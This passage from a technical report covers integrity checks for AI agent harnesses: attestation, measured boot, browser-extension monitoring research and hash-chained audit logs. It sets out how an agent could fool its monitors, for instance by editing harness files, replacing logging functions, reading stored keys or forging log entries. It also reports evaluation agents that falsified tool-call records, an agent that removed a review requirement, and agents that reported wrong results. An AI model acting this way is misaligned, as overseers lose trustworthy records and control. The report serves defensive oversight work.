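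Anyone who can edit the database can make a change look approved, so Kim and Spafford recommended storing it on read-only media. They also wanted the checker to run without relying on other programs on the machine, which an intruder could have altered. A harness that checks itself by calling command-line tools is vulnerable in the same way if the agent can replace those tools.

Read-only storage makes legitimate updates awkward. Each approved change requires a new database entry, which somebody has to install securely. Most files on a working machine are supposed to change, and an administrator who receives thousands of harmless alerts may overlook one that indicates tampering.

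### Signatures, and checks at every read

Code signing removes the need to keep a list of hashes for every release. The publisher signs a hash of the program, and the user's machine checks the signature before installing or running the program. The signature identifies the publisher, but it does not show that overseers approved this version. An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature unless someone has revoked that signature. The signature also does not cover anything the user added later, such as permission rules or extensions.

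A file can change between a scheduled check and the moment a program uses it. Linux has several mechanisms that narrow this gap. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as programs run or open them, under a policy the administrator sets. It can record each hash or deny access to files that lack a valid signature. Another mechanism, dm-verity, protects a whole read-only disk volume by checking each block as the kernel reads it.

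The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes a similar check for individual files on a disk that otherwise remains writable. The kernel splits the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It then groups the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats until a single hash remains. With the recommended settings, one block holds 128 hashes. A 64-megabyte harness would have 16,384 blocks of data, 128 blocks of hashes above them, and one block at the top. To check any one block of data, the kernel computes three hashes instead of hashing the whole file. If the data do not match, the read fails.

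Enabling fs-verity on a file makes its contents read-only, but someone with the right permissions can still rename or delete the file and put another in its place. The kernel accepts a replacement without fs-verity unless a separate policy forbids it. The Linux kernel documentation warns that people easily overestimate what fs-verity's built-in signatures achieve. To protect a harness, the machine would also need a rule that allows the harness to run only from protected, signed files.

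### Measuring a machine as it starts

All these checks run under the kernel, and an altered kernel could skip them. Measured boot therefore begins earlier. Each component hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most modern computers. The chip keeps registers that software can update only by this rule:

new = H(old || H(component))

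Here H is a hash function and || joins two values end to end. The register resets to a fixed value when the machine restarts.

In a simplified example, the register starts at 0, each component has a small number in place of its hash, and the register is updated by the rule new = 3 × old + number. The approved bootloader, kernel and harness have the numbers 4, 7 and 2, respectively.

| What the machine loads | Register after each step |
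|---|---|
| Bootloader (4), kernel (7), harness (2) | 4, 19, 59 |
| Bootloader (4), harness (2), kernel (7) | 4, 14, 49 |
| Bootloader (4), altered kernel (8), harness (2) | 4, 20, 62 |

The second row has the same components in a different order, and the third has one altered component in the right order. Both end at the wrong value. Order matters because a component that starts earlier can interfere with those that start later. Anyone could work out a number that brings the toy register back to 59, but nobody has a practical way to do this with a real hash function, so an altered kernel that has already been measured cannot erase the evidence by loading something else.

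The machine also keeps a readable list of what it loaded. An overseer can apply the rule to the list and compare the result with the register. If the two differ, the list is false or incomplete.

The TPM relies on other components to measure software, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. Nothing measures the first of these components, often code in read-only memory, so overseers must trust its manufacturer. In their example, the chain of measurements ends at the kernel, though they note that the kernel could also measure an application. For an agent, the kernel would have to do this, because otherwise the chain would not cover the harness.

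### Proving it to someone elsewhere

In remote attestation, a machine sends a signed report of its software to someone who cannot inspect it directly. RFC 9334, written by Birkholz and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, defines the roles in this process. The attester is the machine that produces this evidence, the verifier judges it, and the relying party uses the verdict to make a decision.

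Suppose a company wants to let an agent on a rented machine work on its private code. The rented machine is the attester, the company's code server is the relying party, and its security team runs the verifier. The exchange could go like this:

1. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
2. The machine signs its measurements together with the nonce, using a key that the agent and harness cannot reach.
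3. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with reference values, the known results for approved software.
4. The code server receives the verdict and decides whether to admit the agent.

Without the nonce, the machine could save a good report on Monday and send it again on Tuesday, after someone had changed the harness. The nonce proves that the machine signed the report after receiving the challenge, but Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may sign values it recorded much earlier, such as at boot. If the machine last restarted a week ago and someone altered the harness an hour ago, a freshly signed report could still contain the approved values.

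The part of the machine that takes the measurements must also be isolated from the part it measures. Otherwise the same-privilege problem returns, and the altered software can report that it is unaltered.

### Trusted execution environments

A company that rents a machine must also guard against the machine's owner, whose hypervisor can normally read and change everything in a customer's virtual machine. A trusted execution environment is a region that the processor isolates from the rest of the computer, including the operating system or hypervisor. Confidential virtual machines extend this protection to a whole virtual machine and encrypt its memory. The processor can also sign a report of what the region contained when it started. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat several leading designs with fairly cheap equipment, so such a report is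 reliable only if the server is physically secure.

An agent that shares an environment with its harness is already inside the environment's outer boundary, so overseers who want protection from the agent need a second boundary within the environment.

### What an approved manifest would list

Overseers can compare measurements with reference values only if someone has recorded what they approved. For a server, this record might be a list of programs. An agent's record would need more than a hash of the harness, which leaves out most of what determines how the agent behaves and what its overseers see.

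| Item | What the manifest would record | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness binary | Its version and hash | New code that misreports tool calls |
| Interpreter and libraries | A hash of each one the harness loads | A changed library that alters an unchanged harness |
| Tool definitions | Each tool's description, inputs and code | A different tool under a familiar name |
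| System prompt | A hash of the complete text sent to the model | The loss of an instruction to ask before deleting files |
| Permission settings | The rules in force once all sources are combined | A rule that removes the need for approval |
| Extensions | Every hook, plug-in and tool server, with its version | Added code that edits results on their way to the transcript |
| Model identifier | The exact version, with a hash of the weights where possible | A different model behind the same harness |

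Permission settings need particular care because each rule file could match its approved copy even though the overall set of rules had changed, for example because a file was missing.

The model is the hardest item to verify. Most harnesses call a model on the provider's servers, so overseers cannot hash its weights and must accept the provider's label. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a possible alternative, a protocol called SVIP that uses a model's internal activity to indicate which model produced an output.

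Ordinary credentials do not fill these gaps. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model or using tampered infrastructure. Draft standards for listing approved software already exist. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* page includes a 2026 draft of a "Concise Reference Integrity Manifest", which could carry an agent's reference values if suppliers agreed on what to put in it.

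### Systems that attest agents

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) covers three rows of the table. Before an agent's model runs, ATI compares the model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt with values recorded at set-up, and blocks the request if any differ. It identifies each tool by its module and function name, so new code that kept both names might pass. The check runs once, inside the same process as the system's monitor, and does not measure binaries, containers or the host. The design exists only as a simulation.

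*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs several agents in one confidential virtual machine, with a graphics processor that has similar protections. Its attestation reports cover the platform, the agent's code, the model and any add-on weights, the policy on what the agent may do, the user's input and the result. Omega also separates agents from the code that enforces policy inside the virtual machine. A small monitor runs at the most privileged level, the policy code runs below it, and agents run at the bottom. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, notes that agents can include their attested identity in messages so that other agents can check it before working with them.

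Omega took 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent. To save time, it reuses measurements of parts that have not changed and adds only new ones, so attesting an input and its output takes about 0.2 seconds.

Bodea and colleagues also used an automated prover to verify the attestation protocol. It showed that if a user accepts a report, the result must have come from a genuine Omega system in the stated configuration, provided that the hardware's own attestation works. The proof does not cover the prototype, which lacked the privilege levels that separate agents from the monitor. The researchers ran their performance tests without those levels or measured boot, and they estimated the overhead of switching between levels separately. They exclude physical attacks and do not defend against components compromised after being checked.

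*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) presents a hardware-based supervisor for computing clusters, where one command from an agent can occupy thousands of processors for hours. Each machine has a small USB device with a signing key that never leaves it. Every process in a job runs under a supervisor program, which regularly sends a group of coordinating computers a signed message with the device's status, "clean" or "dirty". In return, the coordinators grant a lease, a permission that soon expires. The supervisor pauses the process if the lease lapses and kills it if the device reports tampering.

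Metere ran 12 scenarios on a 16-process job, 11 of them attacks or failures, including replayed messages and two of the four coordinators colluding. In every case the system either carried on correctly or stopped safely. When Metere detached the device, the first process died 293 milliseconds later, and the system had expelled all 16 about 13 seconds after that. In separate runs with 16 agents, a gate refused all 24 launches prompted by planted instructions and allowed the other 108. Supervision added about three seconds to the start of a job and did not measurably slow its computation.

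The system does not show that the approved harness is running, because the device signs its own status rather than a hash of the harness. The gate controls which program a job may start but relies on the site's file permissions to protect that program's contents. Someone with access to the job's account can stop the supervisor, and Metere excludes physical attacks on the device. The tests used one computer and one device. When a test required a single process to lose its device, a file stood in for the device. Metere's company sells the device, and the paper reports no independent tests.

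Signed extensions are a more modest step. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, describes enclawed-oss, a harness that admits an extension only if it has a signed manifest of what it may do. OpenClaw, the popular harness it derives from, does not enforce signatures on plug-ins. In Metere's tests on 1,600 chat messages, enclawed-oss caught every planted mismatch between actions and audit records, and OpenClaw caught none. Catching these mismatches is not evidence that enclawed-oss would reject altered code. The threat model also excludes an attacker who compromises the harness process itself.

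### Changes after the check

A correct measurement can become out of date immediately, because a machine's state may change right after it produces its evidence. Birkholz and colleagues accept this limit and aim only to make the evidence recent enough for the decision. The file that is checked may also not be the file that runs. While writing the rules for his cluster gate, Metere found that it could have inspected one script while the scheduler ran another with the same name. The gate now refuses requests when it cannot determine which file will run.

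Repeating the measurement narrows the gap but adds delay. If Omega remeasured its model before each step of a task with 12 tool calls, the checks alone would take over three minutes. Reusing the earlier measurement avoids the delay but does not detect later changes. Omega's design relies instead on isolation to keep measured components unchanged, so the missing privilege levels in its prototype matter.

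Hardware can also limit how often a machine can prove its state. In Metere's setup, the device could make only about 20 signatures a second. When about 28 processes had to renew their leases at once, eight missed the deadline and paused for about a second. A cluster with a device on every machine would have more capacity, but Metere has not yet tested one.

Read-only images reduce the need for repeated checks. An operator can put the harness, interpreter, libraries and settings on a volume protected by dm-verity and give the agent a separate writable folder for its work. The agent then cannot edit the harness on disk, though it could still hook code in memory. Every update requires a new image and usually a restart, even for a one-line change to the permission rules. This would frustrate a user who likes to add rules or extensions mid-session.

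### Approved code that does the wrong thing

The hash of a Python interpreter is the same whatever script it runs. A check that covers programs only as they start can miss an altered script, because the interpreter reads the script as data. Metere's gate therefore checks the script that an interpreter will run instead of the interpreter. Adding scripts to the manifest helps verify the harness, but a coding agent writes new scripts as it works, and nobody can approve their hashes in advance.

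Prompt injection is harder still, because a web page can redirect an agent while every item in the manifest matches. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with AEGIS, a system that attests to what an agent does. AEGIS gives each agent on a cluster a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data that its task allows. A program on each machine uses eBPF to record the agent's system calls and sends signed evidence to a central verifier. The verifier also issues random challenges so that a machine cannot delay its reports.

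With checks every second, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in the tests, typically in under a second, and raised no false alarms on the harmless workflows. The profiles alone caught 75% of attacks, and the rest required a search for known attack patterns. A hijacked agent that does damage within its profile, such as writing false results to a file it is allowed to edit, could evade both methods. The design also assumes the attacker does not start with administrator access to the cluster.

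Verification also leaves any flaws in the approved version in place. If reviewers approve a harness that drops failed commands from its log, each later check will confirm that the same faulty harness is running. Metere found 12 defects only when moving the cluster system from software keys to the real device. A hash check would have passed the faulty code because it was the code its developer intended to run.

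Metere's tests with agents show that a correct launch doesn't guarantee a correct result. Each of 16 agents had to run a physics simulation and report the pressure. In the best of three runs, the supervisor and gate behaved as designed for every agent, but only five agents reported a pressure within 1% of the value in their own simulation logs. The wrong answers looked like ordinary results, and he found them by recalculating each figure from the logs, independently of the agents.

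### Keeping up with legitimate updates

Vendors often release new versions of coding harnesses, users change settings, and self-improving agents rewrite their own tools. If overseers are slow to update the reference values, these changes will cause many false alarms. If they let the machine save its current state as the new reference, the next update will make any existing tampering part of the approved state.

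A compromise is to require a signed record for each update, containing the hashes of the old and new manifests, the reason for the change and the approver's signature. The verifier would accept a new manifest only if an unbroken chain of these records linked it to one that was already trusted. It should also reject manifests that have been replaced, or someone could restore a version with a known flaw. The agent must not have access to the signing key.

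Metere's cluster system does something similar for policy changes. An administrator's approval is tied to the hash of the current policy and everything before it, so nobody can reuse the approval later. Each change also cancels all leases, which forces every process to renew under the new rules.

Such records add work because someone has to read each change before signing it. If they sign without reading, the record proves only that they signed. Auditor models could help with the reading, subject to the error rates described earlier.

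Overseers can reduce the work by measuring only the parts that rarely change. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) does this with a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs or outputs. The trusted environment measures the guardrail and the code around it before the developer loads the agent. Each signed report contains that measurement and a hash of the input and response. The developer can then update the agent without publishing its code or getting a new manifest approved, but users learn only which guardrail program handled the exchange, not which agent produced the response.

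## What does browser-extension research show about monitors inside the watched environment?

Attestation can show that an approved monitor started, but the monitor may then have to run beside code that tries to mislead it. Web browsers have long had this problem. A browser runs a page's scripts without trusting them, and extensions, the small programs people add to block advertisements or fill in passwords, read and change the same page. Researchers who study how sites track visitors often put their recording tools in the page too. An agent's harness is in a similar position when its logging code shares a process or a user account with the agent's commands.

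### Isolated worlds

Firefox extensions once ran with all of the user's privileges, so they could read and write the user's files and start other programs. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) examined 25 popular extensions and found that 88% didn't need all of these privileges. The extra privileges were dangerous because a malicious site could gain them by exploiting a bug in an extension.

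Chrome's extension system includes a protection called isolated worlds. Boodman (2010), in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*, explains that an extension and a page can each change the page's content and see the other's changes, but they cannot exchange references to JavaScript objects. If the page replaces one of its own functions, the extension still has the original.

This separation protects the extension's code but not the information it reads. If a page's script changes a displayed price from $50 to $5, the extension reads $5. The page's and extension's worlds also share a process, so an attack that can read the process's memory may reach the extension's data. *Extensions Security FAQ*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes the separation as a soft boundary that slightly protects an extension from the page. It was not meant to protect the page from the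 extension, which can change anything on a site it has permission to access.

Isolation also limits what a monitor can observe. An extension with its own copies of the browser's functions does not detect the page's calls to the page's copies. A tool can record those calls by putting code into the page's own JavaScript environment, but the page's scripts can then find that code and interfere with it.

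### How pages could corrupt OpenWPM's records

OpenWPM, a research tool that automates Firefox and records what sites do, runs its monitor inside the environment it watches. *Analysing and strengthening OpenWPM's reliability* (Krumnow, Jonker and Karsch, 2022) tested whether sites could recognise the tool and corrupt its data. At least 76 studies had used OpenWPM by then.

Two of OpenWPM's main instruments, for network traffic and cookies, use the browser's own functions. The third records JavaScript calls by replacing built-in functions inside the page with versions that log each call and pass it on. These replacements changed about 250 properties that a page could inspect. Krumnow and colleagues built a test page to look for such signs, and it identified OpenWPM every time on four computers.

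They then searched 100,000 popular sites for scripts that check for automated browsers. About 14% of the sites had one on the front page, and about 19% had one on the front page or on up to three further pages. Most of these scripts look for any automated browser, but 356 sites ran scripts that checked specifically for OpenWPM. On 331 of those sites, the script came from a company that fights advertising fraud.

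Such a check does not mean that a site tampers with anything. The researchers demonstrated corruption of the records themselves, in a laboratory, with these results:

| Could a page… | Result |
|---|---|
| stop the recording? | Yes, for JavaScript calls |
| add false entries? | Yes, but only for the site being visited, because code outside the browser fills in the site's name |
| change or delete stored entries? | No, because the storage code treats everything it receives as data |
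| act without leaving an entry? | Yes, in some newly created frames (pages within the page), and some scripts could escape an option that saves only JavaScript files |

The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluations likewise falsified new entries but apparently not stored ones. OpenWPM's handling of the site's name suggests a precaution for harnesses. A recorder outside the agent's environment can add the session, time and machine to each entry, so that these labels are correct even if the rest of the entry is false.

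Krumnow and colleagues wrote an improved version that sends records through a private channel the page's scripts cannot reach, and adds the instrument to new frames as the page creates them. For the third gap, they advise researchers who expect hostile sites to save all traffic, because no filter can reliably tell disguised code from text.

The new version also hides the signs of automation, which allowed a comparison. The researchers ran both versions at about the same time on 1,417 sites that check for automated browsers:

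| | Ordinary OpenWPM | Hidden version |
|---|---|---|
| Network requests | 265,770 | 274,942 |
| Audio and video requests | 378 | 552 |
| Cookies | 55,853 | 46,736 |
| Cookies suitable for tracking | 5,307 | 2,282 |

The share of traffic from advertisers and trackers was almost the same for the ordinary tool and the hidden browser. A study of advertising traffic might therefore have reached the right answer with the ordinary tool, but a study of tracking cookies would have counted more than twice as many as the hidden browser received. Krumnow and colleagues describe the evaluation as limited in scope, but it shows that an accurate record can still mislead, because websites behaved differently when they could detect the tool.

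Hiding a monitor does not secure its records, however, because a page can assume the monitor is present and attack it without looking for it first. Hiding would also be difficult in a coding harness, where the agent may be able to read the harness's source code.

### Recording from inside the engine

Krumnow and colleagues recommend moving instruments out of the page. *VisibleV8* (Jueckstock and Kapravelos, 2019) had already done this by modifying V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It records calls as the engine runs them, so it does not need to replace any of the page's functions. A page's script would have to break out of the engine's normal limits to alter the recorder.

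Monitoring from the engine also gives better coverage. A tool inside the page can wrap many objects to observe how scripts use them, but Jueckstock (2020), in *Monitoring JavaScript with VisibleV8*, notes that it cannot wrap the global object, which holds the names available to every script. The tool would need a list, made beforehand, of the properties to watch. VisibleV8 needs no such list, and Jueckstock used it to find 46 signs that scripts use to detect automated browsers. Content that checked for these signs loaded on 29% of the 50,000 most popular sites.

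VisibleV8's developers kept their modified browser working through ten versions of Chrome without difficulty, although maintenance is the usual objection to modifying a browser. The modification needed fewer than 600 lines of code, only 67 of which changed how V8 already behaved. VisibleV8 also ran faster than equivalent instruments inside the page. OpenWPM did not modify the browser's source code, yet it used an outdated version of Firefox for 71% of the 20 months that Krumnow and colleagues checked.

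*Web Execution Bundles* (2025) makes a related criticism of OpenWPM. Shared, well-tested code helps researchers avoid their own mistakes, but it cannot remove errors caused by browser features that prevent a tool from measuring some properties accurately. Similarly, better logging code in a harness cannot record a command that the tool wrapper never passes to it.

### Detecting replaced functions, and freezing the originals

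A defender can also use the signs that reveal OpenWPM to find a function that someone has replaced. A browser's fingerprint is the combination of details, such as its version, operating system, fonts and screen size, that a site can use to recognise a visitor. Privacy tools alter some of these details. *FP-Scanner* (Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2018) detected the alterations by looking for contradictions, such as a browser that reports one operating system but has features found only on another. It could sometimes also recover the original value.

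Replacing a built-in function can also create inconsistencies. When a script reads the text of a built-in function, the browser normally returns a standard placeholder, but for OpenWPM's replacements it returned the logging code. Errors inside the replacements also left traces of OpenWPM in the list of calls leading to the error.

The mismatched outputs and timings in OpenAI's falsified tool calls were contradictions of the same kind. An overseer can look for such contradictions without a trusted copy of the tool wrapper.

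But consistent results are weak evidence that nothing has changed. The hidden version of OpenWPM altered the same functions as the ordinary one but passed all of its developers' fingerprint tests. *FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan, Munir and colleagues, 2024) uses traffic solicited from 20 bot services to study how altered fingerprints help bots avoid detection. An agent that learned which contradictions its overseers check for could avoid producing them.

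Hardened JavaScript, a restricted version of JavaScript that the software company Agoric developed with others, is designed to prevent replacement by freezing the language's built-in objects before any untrusted code runs. Later code can use these objects but cannot change them. A program can also freeze its own objects and run untrusted code in a compartment that contains only what the program shares.

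A harness written in JavaScript could freeze the relevant objects before loading a plug-in, so that the plug-in can't replace the function that writes the log. The freeze must happen before anyone alters the objects, because freezing an altered object preserves the alteration. Legitimate monitors that work by replacing built-in functions must also be installed before the freeze, and libraries that modify built-in objects may stop working. Freezing protects objects only while the process runs, so an agent that can edit the harness's files could remove the freezing step before the next start.

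### Checking an extension's files

Chrome protects installed extensions against changes on disk. The Chrome Web Store supplies a signed list of expected hashes for each extension's files. The code that reads this list (Chromium, 2014) stores one top hash per file, computed from blocks of data, much as fs-verity does. Chromium's *Beginning of support for extension content verification* describes the goal as detecting damage from disk errors or malware while the browser runs. If a check fails, the browser disables the extension. According to PixieBrix's *Troubleshooting extension corruption errors*, a help page from an extension developer, users who installed the extension from the store can then ask the browser to repair it.

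In a bug report discussion, a Chromium engineer wrote that this check can only slightly hinder local software that can change any file, because such software can alter Chrome itself to switch off the check. He saw the check's main purpose as drawing a clearer line between legitimate software, which changes extensions in the documented ways, and malicious software, which edits the browser's files.

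Signed records of approved updates would similarly distinguish approved from unapproved changes in a harness, because a permission rule that changed without a signed record would need an explanation. The records would not stop an agent from editing the rules directly, but such edits could no longer be excused as routine.

File checks also miss code that an extension downloads after installation. Under Manifest V3, the current rules for Chrome extensions, developers who distribute through the store must include all of an extension's logic in the package so that reviewers can inspect what will run. But Chromium notes that this is a store policy that the browser doesn't enforce. The browser cannot prevent an extension from containing an interpreter that follows commands from a server, since the commands look like ordinary data.

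An AI agent resembles that interpreter because it can follow instructions in any text it fetches. A ban on remote code would therefore have to cover remote text too, which would stop the agent from doing most of its work.

When an update to a Chrome extension asks for new permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. A harness could treat plug-in updates the same way, instead of applying the old approval to the new version. When a user removes an extension, scripts it has already put into open pages may keep running until the user leaves or reloads those pages. Deleting a suspicious plug-in from a harness may likewise leave its changes in memory, so overseers should also restart the harness.

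### Checks that share a location with what they check

Sites have also tried to detect changes to their own pages. A web tripwire is a script in a page that checks whether the page arrived as the server sent it. In *Detecting In-Flight Page Changes with Web Tripwires*, Reis, Gribble and colleagues (2008) used a tripwire when most pages travelled without encryption, and found that about 1% of 50,000 visitors received an altered page. The team's summary, the University of Washington's *In-Flight Web Page Modifications*, attributes 70% of the changes to proxy software on visitors' own computers and others to internet providers and firewalls. Many changes had an innocent purpose, such as blocking pop-ups, but some introduced security flaws into previously safe pages.

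Anyone who can alter a web page can also alter or remove the tripwire that checks it for changes. Reis and colleagues still learned a great deal because most of the software that changed pages had no reason to interfere with the tripwire. Similarly, a self-test inside a harness may catch a careless edit by an agent that only wants to finish its task, but it offers little protection against an agent that expects the test.

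The same weakness affects hashes. Silverlock, Allworth and Galicer, in *How Cloudflare verifies the code WhatsApp Web serves to users*, give the example of someone who downloads an operating system and checks it against a hash on the download page. An intruder who controls the site can replace both the file and the hash, so the check will still pass.

Developers sometimes try to solve this with a keyed hash, which is computed from the data and a secret key so that someone who edits the data without knowing the key cannot produce a matching value. But if a harness stores the key in its own program or in a file under the user's account, an agent with access to that account may be able to read it. The agent could then edit the log and compute a new value that passes the check. Encrypting the key does not help if the harness can decrypt it without outside help, because the agent can obtain whatever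 the harness uses to decrypt it.

OpenWPM had a simpler version of the problem. It labelled its records with a random identifier but sent them through the page, where a script could learn the identifier and attach it to false records. A keyed hash whose key is stored in the agent's environment can still reveal accidental damage and edits by software that doesn't recompute the hash. To detect edits by the agent, overseers need either a key that the agent cannot read or use, or a copy of the expected hash that the agent cannot change.

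### Publishing what a site should serve

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its servers cannot read them, but its web version downloads the encryption code from those servers each time it loads. A compromised server could therefore send altered code to one chosen user. Code Verify, an extension from Meta, addresses this weakness of encrypted messaging in a browser by storing the expected hash of the code with another company.

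When WhatsApp releases a new version, it publishes the code on its own servers and sends a hash of it to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The extension hashes the code the user's browser receives, fetches the expected hash from Cloudflare over a separate connection, and compares the two. An intruder who altered the code on WhatsApp's servers would also have to change the hash at Cloudflare to pass the code off as genuine.

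Meta's *WhatsApp Code Verify* (2022) describes the result of its code check as a traffic light. Green means the code matches, red indicates a possible security problem, and orange means the page needs reloading or another extension is interfering. Harness monitors could also use an orange state. A monitor that cannot complete its check should report that, since overseers may otherwise take the absence of an alarm as a pass.

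The extension must also make sure that the code it checks is the code the browser runs. It downloads each script again to compute the hash, and a dishonest server could send a clean copy the second time. Code Verify therefore rejects the page if the second copy did not come from the browser's own cache (Rosenberg, Alkotob and colleagues, 2026, *Improving the Trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*). Metere's cluster gate had to handle a similar mismatch.

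Code Verify now covers Meta's WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT) would build similar checks into the browser for any site to use. A participating site would publish a manifest, a list of hashes for its files, in a public log designed so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. If the site sent code whose hash was not in the log, the browser would block it.

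In *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, Rosenberg stresses that WAICT's log only lets other people inspect the code and does not decide whether it is safe. A user who received malicious code could prove what the site had sent, and an auditor might find it even if the user never noticed. Auditors can only do this if there are few enough versions to read. A site that served 100,000 versions at once could hide an attack in one of them, so the design limits how long old versions remain valid, for example to a week.

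An intruder might instead withdraw the site from WAICT, serve malicious code, and enrol the site again. The design therefore records each withdrawal. Rosenberg also proposes a waiting period after withdrawal, perhaps 24 hours, during which browsers would still accept only logged code from the site. The intruder would have to serve logged code or leave the site broken until the period ended, which gives the site's owner time to respond.

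A similar delay on changes to project settings would have given people time to object when the coding agent briefly removed its project's review requirement. This would inconvenience teams, since a developer with an urgent fix would also have to wait or get a second person to waive the delay.

WAICT is still at an early stage. In May, Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026) announced a prototype in a test version of Firefox and described it as unfinished. In July, Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) still called WAICT a new proposal. The scheme could also help people who use AI systems through a web page. Rosenberg notes that many confidential AI services, which promise to keep a user's data hidden from the operator, do the last step of their verification in the browser. A successful result proves little if the server can change the code that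 performs this step.

### Where a coding agent differs from a web page

These defences all assume that the browser works. Krumnow and colleagues considered sites that could send any content but could not break the browser's security, and Rosenberg states that users of WAICT must trust the browser. This is reasonable for a web page, because the browser prevents the page's scripts from editing the browser's files or starting other programs.

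A coding agent may have a command line and write access to the folder that contains its harness, a level of access that browser developers do not try to defend against. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* explains that no application can protect itself from someone who can run software with the user's own privileges, because that person can replace programs, change settings and read any of the user's data. If a web page could corrupt a certain kind of record from inside the browser, a coding agent with such access could probably corrupt the equivalent record in a harness, and a defence that works against web pages may still fail against the agent.

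The old Firefox extensions, which could access the user's files and programs, resemble coding agents more closely than modern web pages do. Chrome's designers responded by limiting what extensions could do, and closer monitoring would not have had the same effect. A harness can do the same by running the agent's commands under a separate account or in a virtual machine, with the recorder outside. Isolated worlds, frozen objects and file checks then become much more useful, because the agent can no longer edit the software that enforces them.

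Chrome's debugger permission lets an extension automate websites, but Chromium says it should not allow the extension to install other extensions, change the browser's settings or run programs outside the browser's sandbox. An AI agent limited to this permission would have no direct way to edit a harness on the host. If the agent runs in Chrome for Testing, a version meant for automation, the browser will not update itself. Chromium warns against using that version on untrusted sites, which an agent on the open web can hardly avoid.

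The agent's observations remain easy to alter. A page's scripts can change the text the agent reads, and so can any other extension with access to the site. Overseers therefore need an approved list of everything installed in the agent's browser, not only the agent's own software. A site can also recognise an automated browser and send it different content, as the comparison of the two OpenWPM versions suggests. The transcript would then accurately record what the agent saw, but a person who visited the same address would see something else. To detect this, an overseer could save the page as the agent received it and compare it with the same address loaded at about the same time in an ordinary browser. Advertisements, news and prices change between visits anyway, so a difference would be a reason to inspect the page but wouldn't prove that someone had altered it.

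## How can a log of an agent's actions be made tamper-evident?

Overseers often read an agent's log days or weeks after the agent ran, so they need to know that the log hasn't changed since then. Log designers have worked on this problem since the 1990s, and many of their methods build on the hash chain, which Git uses to protect a project's history.

### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, the recorder (the component that writes the log) stores a value beside each entry, using this rule:

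hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i and hᵢ is its chain value. The rule is almost the same as the one for a TPM's registers, and H and || have the same meanings. Each chain value depends on its own entry and, through the previous chain value, on every earlier entry.

Suppose an agent's log has four entries, each with a number, and a toy rule replaces the hash function: multiply the previous chain value by 7, add the entry's number and keep the last two digits. The chain starts at 0. After the session, an intruder changes the second entry from "two tests failed" to "all tests passed", which changes its number from 35 to 50.

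| Entry | Number | Original chain value | Chain value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent runs the tests | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Two tests failed (changed to: all tests passed) | 35 (changed to: 50) | 19 | 34 |
| 3. Agent edits a file | 48 | 81 | 86 |
| 4. Agent reports that it has finished | 21 | 88 | 23 |

If the intruder changes only the text of entry 2, the value stored beside it is still 19. An overseer who recomputes the chain gets 34 instead of 19 and discovers the change.

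As with a Git history, though, an intruder who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the last three chain values. Only someone with an outside copy of the original final value, 88, can tell that the log should not end in 23.

How much an intruder can rewrite undetected depends on when the overseer made that outside copy. If the overseer copied the value 19 after the second entry, they could detect a change to either of the first two entries, but not to the last two.

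### Keys that the recorder erases

A keyed hash protects entries that have not yet been copied elsewhere, but only until an intruder finds the key. *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (Bellare and Yee, 1997) proposes limiting the damage by having the recorder replace its key as the log grows. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) combines a new key for every entry with a hash chain and encryption.

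The recorder starts with a key, k₁, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. After using a key to protect an entry, the recorder hashes the key to get the next one, kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ), and erases the old one. The trusted machine can compute every key from k₁ and check the whole log. An intruder who takes over the recorder at entry 3 gets k₃ and can compute all later keys, but not k₁ or k₂, because there is no practical way to reverse the hash function. The intruder can therefore forge everything from entry 3 onwards, but cannot change an earlier entry from "two tests failed" to "all tests passed" without detection.

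This helps only if the agent gains control of the recorder after the events that overseers want to know about. An agent that controls the recorder from the start has the first key and can forge every log entry.

The recorder must also erase its old keys permanently, but a backup or a saved copy of a virtual machine may still contain them. If a recorder ran inside a container, a reset like those in OpenAI's July evaluations could restore an old key along with the rest of the container's old state.

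An intruder can also delete the end of the log, which may make it look as if the machine crashed. A recorder can make this easier to notice by adding a protected entry every minute, even when the agent does nothing. If the machine was clearly still running after the last valid entry, the overseer has a reason to investigate.

### Trees and witnesses

To check one old entry against a recent chain value, an overseer needs data from every entry in between. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that this could take 800 megabytes for a random entry in a log of 80 million. Their system needed only 3 kilobytes because it arranged the hashes in a tree, called a Merkle tree, much as fs-verity does for the blocks of a file.

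For a four-entry log, the recorder hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the two pair values together to get a single value called the root. The resulting tree of hashes supports two kinds of proof.

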